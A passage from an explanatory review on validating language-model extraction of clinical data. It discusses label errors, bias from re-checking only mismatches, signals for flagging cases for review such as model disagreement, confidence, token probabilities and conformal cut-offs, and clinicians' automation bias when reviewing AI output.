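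For the 90 development patients, the team only spot-checked the database. One of the worst fields was the date of the baseline ECOG score, which rates how well a patient manages everyday activities. For 24 patients, the database had no date but the model gave one. The team re-read the notes and found a date for 23 of them, so nearly all the blanks were label errors. But the model's date was correct for only 14 of those 23. For the other nine, both the database and the model were wrong, and a reviewer who accepted the model's answer would have replaced a blank with a wrong date.

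Incomplete labels can also lower the score of a model that finds more values. When Nachbar and colleagues tried a larger Llama model, the share of matching values for the development patients fell from 83.6% to 82.2%, as the larger model filled in more fields that were empty in the database. Some of those extra values may have been correct.

Other label errors come from unclear definitions. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes a test of a tool for reading journal articles, in which reviewers corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels they audited. Most of the corrections came from disagreement about what counted as data sharing rather than from oversights. Correcting such labels one at a time does little good if the next labeller uses the same vague definition.

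### How closely do people agree?

If experts often disagree about a field, no model can match all of them. In the myeloma study, two of four oncologists separately answered each of 500 questions about particular patients. They agreed on 326 (65.2%). The haematologist settled another 143, and the team excluded the remaining 31, mostly because both oncologists had declined to answer.

Only 12 of the 143 settled cases (8.4%) were clinically significant disagreements, in which the two answers had different implications for the patient's care. In 56 cases the answers were interchangeable, and in 52 the difference was clinically insignificant. Counting the interchangeable answers as agreement would raise the agreement rate from 65.2% to 76.4%.

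The seriousness of the errors matters as well as their number. The system made errors on 12.2% of the 469 questions, while the experts disagreed over more than wording or detail on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements. Moll and colleagues note that the comparison may favour the system, because they scored it against settled answers but counted the experts' disagreements before anyone had settled them.

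In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on seven sets of pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech, and measured human agreement on five of the sets. All scores have a maximum of 1.

| Reports | Best model against the agreed labels | One person against another |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodegenerative disease (Dutch) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
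| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma (Dutch) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcoma (Czech) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The close scores do not show that the models are as accurate as people. The human score measures agreement between two fallible readers, while the model's score measures agreement between one fallible reader and labels that people have already discussed and corrected. Suppose two people are each right on 90% of yes/no fields and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of fields. A model that is right on 85% would score higher than that despite being less accurate than either person. Spaanderman and colleagues also chose the best of 90 combinations of model and prompting method for each set of reports, which probably inflates the models' scores slightly.

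### Comparing a model with hospital codes

Without a full set of labels, a team can compare the model's output with data the hospital already holds. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, did this with 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients in the US veterans' health service. A small Llama model searched the notes for diagnoses of substance use disorder in 11 categories, such as alcohol and opioids. The hospital's diagnostic codes were too incomplete to serve as a reference standard. Clinicians may leave out a diagnosis because of stigma, for instance, or because they did not treat the condition at that visit.

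The team first removed 14.6% of the model's extractions with two automatic checks. One checked for words that should or should not appear in a diagnosis, and the other tested whether the extraction resembled any passage in the note. They then selected the 80,006 notes, about 9% of the total, in which the model had found a diagnosis but the visit had no matching code. A larger model from another developer read each note and judged whether the extraction was correct.

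To test the judge, a clinical psychologist reviewed a random sample of 100 of the selected notes. The judge and the psychologist agreed on 87.7% of the extractions without a matching code. Gwet's AC1 was 0.80. Like kappa, this measure allows for chance agreement, but it is more reliable when one answer is much more common than the other. The judge was slightly more lenient than the psychologist. On these 100 notes, the first model scored 0.82 against the judge's answers and 0.78 against the psychologist's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly correct extractions.

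The 0.80 measures how well the judge stands in for one expert on one kind of conflict. It does not measure the accuracy of the extractions or cover notes in which the model and the codes agreed. The team also did not send the judge cases in which a code existed but the model had missed the diagnosis. They considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missed one, since a miss leaves the existing code in place. A registry that needs complete data would have to check those conflicts too.

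### Why re-checking only the mismatches inflates accuracy

A team that corrects the label errors it finds among the mismatches and scores the model again can still undercount the model's errors, because a field counts as a match when the label and the model give the same wrong answer. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 fields and gets 100 wrong. The labels are wrong on 50 fields, and the model gives the same wrong answer on 20 of these and the right answer on the other 30. Correcting those 30 labels reduces the mismatches from 110 to 80, which is still 20 fewer than the model's actual errors.

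| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 (same wrong answer) | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. It matches the labels on 890 fields, 870 where both are right and 20 where both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 89%. A reviewer then re-reads the 110 mismatches without error and corrects the 30 wrong labels. The model now matches on 920 fields, which raises its measured accuracy to 92%. The labels have improved, but the estimate is now two percentage points from the true accuracy instead of one.

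After such a correction, measured accuracy is always too high by the number of errors the labels and the model share, here 20 fields or 2 percentage points. Before it, measured accuracy was only 1 point too low, because the 30 errors found only in the labels more than offset the 20 shared ones. In general, correcting the mismatches brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the labels have more than twice as many errors of their own as they share with the model. The mismatches alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

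In diagnostic testing, this practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It became common with tests that detect an infection by amplifying its DNA. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* that a new test more sensitive than the old one will find infections the old one missed, and these will look like false positives. Laboratories therefore ran a further test on the conflicting specimens and revised the results. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu called the method biased and unscientific and rejected claims that the bias was small. Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the method usually makes a test look better than it is, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all three tests.

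The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against revising only the conflicting results in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests (2007). In its worked example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%), but both are wrong about seven of them. Revising only the conflicting results raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%, while the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%. The FDA points out that even settling the conflicts by coin toss would raise apparent agreement, because only the mismatches can change. In the example of 1,000 fields, a coin would turn about 55 of the 110 mismatches into matches and raise measured accuracy to 94.5%, higher than the careful reviewer's 92%.

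Re-checking only the cases where a test and the reference standard conflict can bring the estimate of the test's accuracy closer to the truth. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, give an invented example in which a test appears to detect 90% of people with a disease when compared with an imperfect older test, but actually detects 95.6%. By calculation from their numbers, re-checking only the conflicts would give 98.6%, which is too high but closer than 90%.

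Studies of language models still use this practice. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, a study of choosing papers for a medical review, reviewers re-examined a label only if all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it. The reviewers could see the models' decisions as they re-examined the labels. They changed five labels, and the study scored the models against the corrected set.

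The same problem affects estimates of human accuracy. In *Beyond human gold standards*, at least four models contradicted the human label for the type of treatment in 88 of 1,020 abstracts, and re-examination changed 38 of those labels. The paper reports that the human labels were 96.3% accurate, which is true only if the other 982 labels were all correct. If people and models made any of the same mistakes, the true accuracy is lower.

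Hier and colleagues avoided the problem by using their re-reading only to explain the errors, without changing the labels or scores. In the myeloma study, counting the 39 defensible answers and the 11 label errors as correct would raise the share of fully correct answers from 75% to 86%, but nobody had re-read the 354 answers that matched the reference standard.

#### Checking some of the matches too

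The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the matches as well. In the example, a reviewer who re-reads all 110 mismatches finds 80 model errors. If the reviewer also re-reads a fifth of the 890 matches, or 178 fields, they should find about 4 shared errors. The total is then:

estimated model errors = errors among the mismatches + (matches × share of sampled matches that are wrong) = 80 + (890 × 4/178) = 100

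This gives the true accuracy of 90%. The estimate is still uncertain, because 4 errors in 178 fields are compatible with about 5 to 50 shared errors overall, and therefore with an accuracy between 87% and 91%. Hawkins and colleagues provide formulas for calculating this uncertainty. In their example, 800 confirmatory tests split evenly among the four combinations of results give an estimate as precise as about 1,450 tests on randomly chosen specimens would.

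The reviewer must also be more reliable than the original labels. If the original labeler re-reads a report with the same misunderstanding, the shared errors will remain. Mixing matches and mismatches in one list, without marking which is which, stops the reviewer from assuming that a match is right.

Re-checking only mismatches is still an efficient way to clean a dataset, as long as nobody uses the result to measure accuracy. In the example, 27% of the mismatches contain a label error, compared with 2% of the matches. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes this approach for a set of medical test questions. The team recomputed the answers with a model, ranked the questions by how far the new answer was from the original, and gave physicians 50 of them to work out independently.

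### What are labels for once a system is running?

A team can use disagreement to select cases without having labels, but it still needs a labelled sample to set thresholds, find the fields where extraction is weak and correct its guidelines.

To set a threshold, a team can apply several flagging rules to the labelled sample and compare each rule's catch rate and the error among the values it accepts. Mahbub and colleagues looked at the spread of scores and chose 0.65 as the cut-off for how closely an extraction must resemble the note. If they had labels for the extractions, they could have counted how many correct ones each cut-off would discard.

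The reference labels need a lower error rate than the target set for the extracted answers. Suppose a team will accept answers without review only if fewer than 3% are wrong. If 2% of the accepted answers and 5% of the labels are wrong, and the errors fall on different fields, about 7% of the answers will not match their labels. The team would then reject a rule that meets its target unless it re-read the mismatches.

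A team can find the fields a model extracts poorly by comparing the model's score on each field with human agreement on the same field. These examples come from Spaanderman and colleagues.

| Field | Best model | Human agreement | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma thickness | 0.96 | 0.85 | None for the model |
| Reason for the pathology request (Dutch soft-tissue tumours) | 0.48 | 0.47 | The definition or the reports |
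| Necrosis (dead tissue) in sarcoma | 0.62 | 0.88 | The model or the prompt |
| Number of strokes in the cerebellum | 0.65 | 0.83 | The model or the prompt |
| Revision of a melanoma report | 0.30 | 0.59 | Probably both |

A better model may extract necrosis more accurately, but it is unlikely to do much better on the reason for the request until people agree on the answer. A team can send every value of a weak field to a clinician, whether or not the models agree, until it has fixed that field.

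Mismatches can also reveal gaps in the guidelines. For their liver tumour reports, Spaanderman and colleagues wrote prompts based on the first labels, found ambiguities when they ran them, and then revised both the labels and the prompts. The best model scored 0.95 on these reports, the highest result in the study. Some of that score may come from fitting the labels and prompts to each other, so a team that works this way needs a fresh sample, labelled under the final guidelines, to measure the system's accuracy.

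## Do other signals choose cases for review better than disagreement?

A hospital can also choose cases for review without a second model, for example by asking the first model how confident it is or by running it several times to see whether the answer changes. Nobody yet knows which signal works best on clinical records. No clinical study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared disagreement between models with another signal using the same number of reviewed cases for each.

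Signals have to be compared at the same review queue length because longer queues catch more errors. Two models disagree on a fixed set of values, so the team can't choose how long that queue is. Most other signals give every value a score, so a team can rank the values and review as many as it has time for.

| Signal | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Whether another model gives the same answer | One run of a second model |
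| Stated confidence | The model's rating of its own answer | Almost nothing |
| Token probability | How strongly the model favoured its answer over the alternatives | Access to the model's probabilities, which some providers withhold |
| Repeated sampling | Whether the same model gives the same answer again | Several more runs, often 5 to 50 |
| Abstaining classifier | Whether the report resembles ones that were hard to classify in training | Many thousands of labelled reports |
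| Past corrections | How often clinicians have overturned similar answers | Nothing beyond the review itself, but it needs time to build up |

Conformal prediction is missing from the table because it is a way of setting a cut-off on one of these scores, using labelled cases.

### Stated confidence

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, used a model's stated confidence to choose cases for review from 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, GPT-5 received three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models. It decided on a final answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Human experts upheld 35 of the 40 answers with the lowest ratings and all 24 answers chosen at random.

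Only 5 of the 40 low-confidence answers were wrong, a flag precision of 12.5%. The low ratings may not have done better than chance. If the five errors had been distributed at random among the 64 checked answers, all five would have been in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time. The ratings also came from a model judging finished answers, and a model rating its own extractions may do better or worse. All three researchers work for Banting Health AI, which developed the extraction system.

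Models' stated confidence ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little difference between them to rank cases by. In a study of myeloma treatment described below, 96% of a model's ratings were 8 or higher out of 10.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a model has to classify how narrow a heart artery is, and it gives a probability of 60% to the category "50–69%" and 35% to "70–99%". The output contains only the first category, but the small gap between the probabilities shows that the choice was close.

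*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap on reports of heart CT scans. A model used the reports to sort the narrowing of each artery into one of six categories, and radiologists did the same for 1,077 arteries. The model's category differed from the radiologist's for 110 of them (10.2%), nearly always by a single step. The odds of an error were 4.15 times as high when the gap was one standard deviation smaller, but only 1.62 times as high when stated confidence was one standard deviation lower.

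These odds account for the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which artery was narrowed. Those three factors alone predicted errors well, with an AUC of 0.805, which means that a randomly chosen error would rank above a randomly chosen correct answer about 80% of the time. Adding the gap raised the AUC by 0.06.

No measure of extraction uncertainty can be expected to find mistakes in the report itself. In 42 arteries, the CT result conflicted with a later, more reliable test on whether there was a serious blockage. The model had extracted the CT result correctly for 38 of them.

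Disagreement can also be scored using probabilities. In the method of *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer instead of writing its own, and the score measures how improbable that answer is according to the second model. This takes less computation than sampling many answers, although the paper does not claim that it always works better.

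### Asking one model many times

Ding tested repeated sampling with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions were competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science problems with four answer options. Participants in a university course asked a model each question 50 times, and Ding measured how many of the 50 answers matched the most common one. The table gives the science results for questions on which at least 80% of the answers matched.

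| Model | Results with at least 80% matching | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its most common answer was wrong almost as often when it was consistent (48%) as it was overall (52%). Checking the 23% of results that were inconsistent would have caught only about 29% of its errors. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, checking the inconsistent 41% would have caught about 61%. Both catch rates are calculated from Ding's rounded figures. In a smaller test of three Claude models, between 20% and 43% of the consistent science answers were wrong.

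These questions are much harder than finding a value in a report, so the error rates should not carry over to extraction, but the underlying problem probably does. Running a model repeatedly exposes errors that vary from run to run, but not those it makes by misreading a sentence the same way each time. Similarly, in the double-entry study of a kidney registry, people caught fewer errors when they retyped their own forms.

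Some of the consistency in Ding's study also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. If a model chooses from a fixed list, a team could shuffle the list between runs so that a bias toward one position isn't mistaken for certainty.

Ding also compared signals directly, using mini on 50 science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for repeated sampling, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

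Repeated sampling may also miss the errors that disagreement misses. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, on average about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's repeated it. There were only 26 such cases, but they suggest that a hospital can't rely on rerunning its models to find the errors they share. Repetition also did little to improve the answers themselves in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), where running one model five times barely changed its agreement with human reviewers.

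### Classifiers that can abstain

American cancer registries have the most experience with automatic deferral to a person. Their neural networks are much smaller than today's language models and are trained on reports that registry staff have already coded. An abstaining classifier can choose "abstain" instead of one of the usual categories. Training penalizes both abstentions and wrong answers, and developers adjust the abstention penalty until the remaining answers are accurate enough.

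In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) used about 320,000 pathology reports to build a classifier that could abstain. They also measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the reports that the abstaining classifier kept. From those figures, we can calculate how many of the ordinary classifier's errors the abstentions would have flagged. These results are for Louisiana and Kentucky.

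| Field | Accuracy on all reports | Sent to a person | Errors caught | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the body | 91% | 44% | 89% | 18% |
| Organ where the cancer began | 92% | 24% | 88% | 29% |
| Tumour type | 78% | 39% | 73% | 42% |
| Exact location within the organ | 65% | 20% | 40% | 69% |

The result for the organ is better than most published results for disagreement, but the classifier was trained on far more labelled reports than most hospitals have. It often abstained when a report mentioned metastasis (cancer that has spread), lymph nodes or several organs. Registries record where a cancer began, which is hard to tell from a sample taken elsewhere in the body.

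Accepting whole reports was much harder because the classifier abstained on different reports for different fields. When organ, tumour type, side and behaviour (such as benign or malignant) all had to pass, it abstained on 67% of reports and got all four values right on only 90% of the rest. According to slides from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), by 2024 the production version was coding 23% to 27% of reports automatically, with over 98% accuracy. Nineteen registries used it, saving about 14,000 hours of work a year.

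A team may not need to train a classifier to abstain. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, applied simple cut-offs to an ordinary classifier's probabilities. For exact location, the best cut-off accepted 138,949 of 371,820 reports and covered more of the rarer locations than the abstaining classifier, which accepted 134,152 at the same accuracy. One of the best scores overall was the gap between the two highest probabilities, the same kind of measure that worked well on the heart scans.

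Disagreement can also improve a single model's probabilities. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, trained 1,000 copies of a classifier from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They then trained one new classifier to reproduce the averages, so it was less certain about reports on which the copies had disagreed. At a target accuracy of 97%, it could code an additional 3.33% of reports for tumour type and 1.81% for exact location. The registry then has to run only one model. However, the copies all learned from the same labels and could share their mistakes.

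### Setting a cut-off with conformal prediction

Every score needs a cut-off below which answers go to a person. De Angeli and colleagues raised theirs in small steps until the accepted answers in a labelled sample were 97% accurate. Conformal prediction works similarly but is designed to guarantee a limit on the error rate in new records. The guarantee requires the new and labelled records to be as alike as if they had been drawn at random from the same set.

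Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 to extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. They scored each finding by its token probabilities, used half of the findings to set a cut-off and tested it on the other half. They aimed for no more than 10% of accepted findings to be wrong. Under this target, 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's findings and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's had to go to review.

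Neither model met the target on the test half, where 13.0% of Llama's accepted findings and 12.4% of GPT-4.1's were wrong. The cut-off was the lowest that met the target in the labelled half, with no margin for chance. A team can add a margin by aiming for a lower error rate in the labelled sample.

Conformal prediction also cannot make a weak score better at identifying errors. The published figures imply that the 19.6% of Llama's findings sent to review contained about 31% of its errors, and the 59.3% of GPT-4.1's contained about 75%. Reviewing the same number of findings at random would have caught about 20% and 59%. The limit also applies only to findings that a model extracts. Llama failed to extract about 18% of the findings that physicians had marked, so these have no score. A second model could find some of them.

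If the limit is too strict for the score, everything goes to a person, as happened for both models when Shrestha and Kim lowered the limit to 5%. *CARE* (2026), which uses conformal cut-offs to flag sentences in medical summaries, likewise found that summaries of long documents still needed a lot of checking.

Cut-offs can also fail when a system moves to a new place. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that decides which pathology reports a cancer registry needs to see. A version trained in Seattle was 98.6% accurate there, but in Kentucky it wrongly passed on 18.3% of the reports that the registry did not need. Retraining on Kentucky reports reduced this to 9.7% and lowered the share of missed cancer reports from 1.0% to 0.3%. The labels were also unreliable. Half of the reports in a sample of 600 had been labelled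 relevant, but careful review found that only 39.8% of the sample were.

### Learning from clinicians' corrections

Clinicians' review decisions also show which kinds of answers tend to be wrong. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used these patterns to choose which patients to check next. The study concerned lines of therapy, the numbered stages of a patient's cancer treatment. A change of drugs usually starts a new line, but a planned transplant after the first drugs may not, and records seldom state what the doctor intended.

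The team, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, used the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma. The histories were already structured data, partly compiled by people from clinical notes. The team used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each of 780 transitions from one treatment to the next began a new line of therapy. Its answers differed from the clinicians' on 56 transitions (7%).

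#### The confidence formula

The method groups transitions by what changed, such as whether the doctor switched, added, removed or repeated drugs. It then estimates the probability that an answer is wrong in three steps:

- share of new lines in the group: r = (a + 1) ÷ (n + 2)
- starting estimate of error: π = 1 − r if the model answered "new line", or r if it answered "same line"
- updated estimate of error: p = (e + 4π) ÷ (m + 4)

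Clinicians have reviewed n transitions in the group and judged a of them to be new lines. The model gave the same answer as in the new case for m of the reviewed transitions, and clinicians overturned e of those answers. The 4 gives the starting estimate as much weight as four reviewed answers, so the starting estimate matters less as reviews accumulate. Confidence in the answer is 1 − p.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten repeated treatments and judged three to be new lines. The model had answered "new line" for four of the ten, and clinicians overturned two of those answers. The model now answers "new line" for another patient. Then r = 4/12 = 0.33, π = 0.67 and p = (2 + 4 × 0.67) ÷ 8 = 0.58, so confidence is 0.42.

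A clinician then reviews a similar "new line" answer and upholds it. Now r = 5/13 = 0.38 and π = 0.62, so confidence rises to p = (2 + 4 × 0.62) ÷ 9 = 0.50. If the clinician had overturned the answer, confidence would have fallen to 0.36.

Confidence in a patient's whole history, C, is the product of the confidences for each transition. For example, C is 0.47 for a patient whose three transitions have confidences of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.95. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest C first. The estimated residual error is the average of 1 − C over the whole cohort, with 1 − C set to zero for reviewed patients.

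#### What the simulations found

Oni and colleagues already had clinicians' decisions for all 136 patients, so they could simulate reviewing the patients in different orders. They drew 100 overlapping groups of 100 patients and revealed the decisions for seven patients at a time. After each round, they added those decisions to the model's prompt as precedents, regardless of which method had chosen the patients. They measured residual error as the share of patients who still had at least one wrong answer.

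| How the next patients were chosen | Reviewed before residual error fell to 5% | Unreviewed patients fully correct after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Past corrections | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Batches of seven patients chosen using past corrections contained an average of 2.0 patients with errors, compared with 1.2 for batches chosen using stated confidence. Nearly all the confidence ratings were high, so multiplying them together mostly put the patients with the longest histories first.

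A real team would have to review more than 44.6% of patients, because it would not know when the error had reached 5%. The estimate based on past corrections fell to 5% only after a median of 56% of patients had been reviewed, when the true error was 2.1%. The estimate based on stated confidence reached 5% only at 84%. These estimates of error may be too high partly because the formula treats a patient's errors as independent. If errors cluster in the same patients, more patients have no errors than the formula predicts.

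The study did not test disagreement between models, so it cannot show whether past corrections are better than disagreement for choosing cases to review. It does show that stated confidence is a weak baseline. The study used one model and one small set of patients. Its groups of 100 were drawn from the same 136 people, so they are too similar to show how much the results would vary elsewhere.

### The type of field and combined signals

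The past-corrections method works because errors are concentrated in certain kinds of transition. The error rates below are calculated from Oni and colleagues' counts.

| Transition | Number | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different class of drug | 488 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Transplant treatment started, added or removed | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| Same treatment repeated | 48 | 13 | 27% |
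| All others | 176 | 21 | 12% |

Checking every transplant and repeated treatment would catch 57% of the errors by reviewing 15% of the transitions, without a second model or a confidence score. That is about as good as the better results for disagreement between two models. The estimate is probably optimistic, though, because these groups were chosen after the errors were known.

The type of field predicts errors in reports too. In the neuroimaging study, even unanimous answers were far less accurate on complex fields than on simple ones. Fields can differ in difficulty even when both take a yes/no answer. The small model tested by Lee and colleagues matched the reviewers on lymphatic invasion in every thyroid report, but on whether lymph nodes from the neck were present in only 75% of them. A team therefore has to measure the error rate of each field on labelled records, and a signal that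 takes more resources to produce is worth using only if it improves on ranking by field alone.

A team can combine signals by training a simple statistical model on labelled cases to predict errors from the field type, the token probabilities and whether two models agreed. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested a similar approach on fields from scanned documents that were not specifically clinical. The average token probability alone had an AUC of about 0.71, and running the model five times gave 0.74. A trained combination of token-probability measures and field type reached 0.88. Replacing the token probabilities with the scanning software's confidence in the characters it had read gave 0.90, because many errors came from poor scans. Hospitals that extract data from scanned or faxed letters could use the same signal.

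With fewer labels, a team can use disagreement only for the fields that clinicians do not already check in full. It could also add disagreement to the past-corrections formula by counting corrections separately for answers where two models agreed and answers where they differed. In the study of patient messages, these counts would soon have shown that "urgent" was usually wrong even when both models chose it. But this works only if clinicians review some of the agreed answers. If the system accepts all of them automatically, there will be no corrections to lower their confidence scores.

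A hospital with a labelled sample can compare the signals itself. It can rank the same extractions by each signal and count the errors in the top 15% of each ranking. If two models disagree on a different share of values, the hospital should use that share as the cutoff for the other signals instead.

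## Do clinicians find and correct the errors they are shown?

Flagging a value improves the database only if the reviewer then records the right answer. The reviewer may instead leave a wrong value in place, replace it with another wrong value, or change a value that was right. In the invented biopsy report, the correct value for chronic damage was "moderate", but the primary model answered "mild" and the second model answered "severe". A reviewer who keeps "mild" leaves the error in place, and one who switches to "severe" replaces it with another error. A reviewer who changes the correct count of 18 glomeruli to the second model's 11 introduces a new error.

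Few studies have tested how well people check extracted fields. Most of the evidence comes from studies of clinicians editing AI-drafted notes and summaries, or reading medical images with an AI suggestion beside them.

### How a displayed answer affects the reader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the more general tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, whether it came from a machine or a person. Automation bias could lead a reviewer to keep the primary model's "mild", while anchoring could lead them to choose between "mild" and "severe" without considering "moderate".

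The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces automation bias to aviation research and takes its clearest experimental estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

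| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Readers also departed from correct suggestions about one time in five (middle column). A reviewer who did the same in a review queue would make some correct values wrong while fixing others.

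The effect may be weaker in a queue built from disagreement. A clinician who opens a flagged value knows that two models gave different answers, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Reading an image also takes more judgement than finding a number in a report. But wrong suggestions are at least as common in most queues as they were in the experiment. In the studies of two models, the primary model was wrong on roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the flagged values, compared with 30% of the later suggestions in the experiment.

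### How many errors do clinicians find in AI drafts?

Whether clinicians find and correct an error depends heavily on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial that randomized 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff assembled some discharge documents from a standard template, and a language model drafted the others for clinicians to edit. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model drafts.

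Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few cases, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. None of the discrepancies in the final records was seriously consequential.

Clinicians may have noticed unsupported statements because nothing in the record matched them. Many extraction errors are more like the wrongly expanded abbreviations, which came from letters that were in the record. The wrong tumour sizes in the thyroid study were real measurements of something else, and "acute rejection" does appear in the invented biopsy report. A reviewer who checks only that a value appears in the text would accept all of these errors.

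The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone has checked. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) asked resident physicians to improve accounts of hospital stays under time pressure, some written by a model and others by physicians. The study covered 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written text, yet senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in it. The residents may have trusted polished prose too much, but they were also editing for completeness, concision and flow, and the AI text may have needed fewer changes of those kinds. A log showing that reviewers upheld most flagged values is similarly ambiguous, because the reviewers may have been right to do so or may not have looked closely.

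Clinicians may also miss most errors when nothing tells them where to look. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors made by AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. It cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If every error the reviewer found was real, the clinicians missed at least about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But some of its findings may have been false alarms, and a vendor has an interest in showing that automated review works.

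Results are more encouraging for speech recognition, an older technology. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which may make it easier to spot than a language model's fluent mistake. Omissions are especially hard to find, according to the same review, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

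Two studies tested tasks closer to extraction. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study by Guido and colleagues in which people screened cancer patients for clinical trials. Those working with AI were as accurate as those who reviewed the charts by hand, and much faster. AI assistance therefore need not make chart review less accurate overall, although it could prevent some errors and introduce as many others. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two people each extracted data from five published studies by hand and checked a model's extractions from five others. They did better with the model's help, but two people are too few to show how a typical reviewer would perform.

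To correct an error in a summary, a clinician has to find it somewhere in several paragraphs and then judge what the record supports. When a specific field is flagged, only the judgment remains. Clinicians will therefore probably correct a larger share of flagged errors than of errors in summaries. The figures for summaries are a closer guide to the unflagged values in the same report. The mammogram study is a closer guide to the flagged value, since each reader had one case and one suggested answer to judge.

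#### Trust, fatigue and false alarms

Clinicians do not check everything they are asked to check. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported verifying an average of 70% of the drafted content. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had seen errors tended to check more. The survey could not show whether clinicians were sensibly skipping the passages least likely to be wrong or had become complacent.

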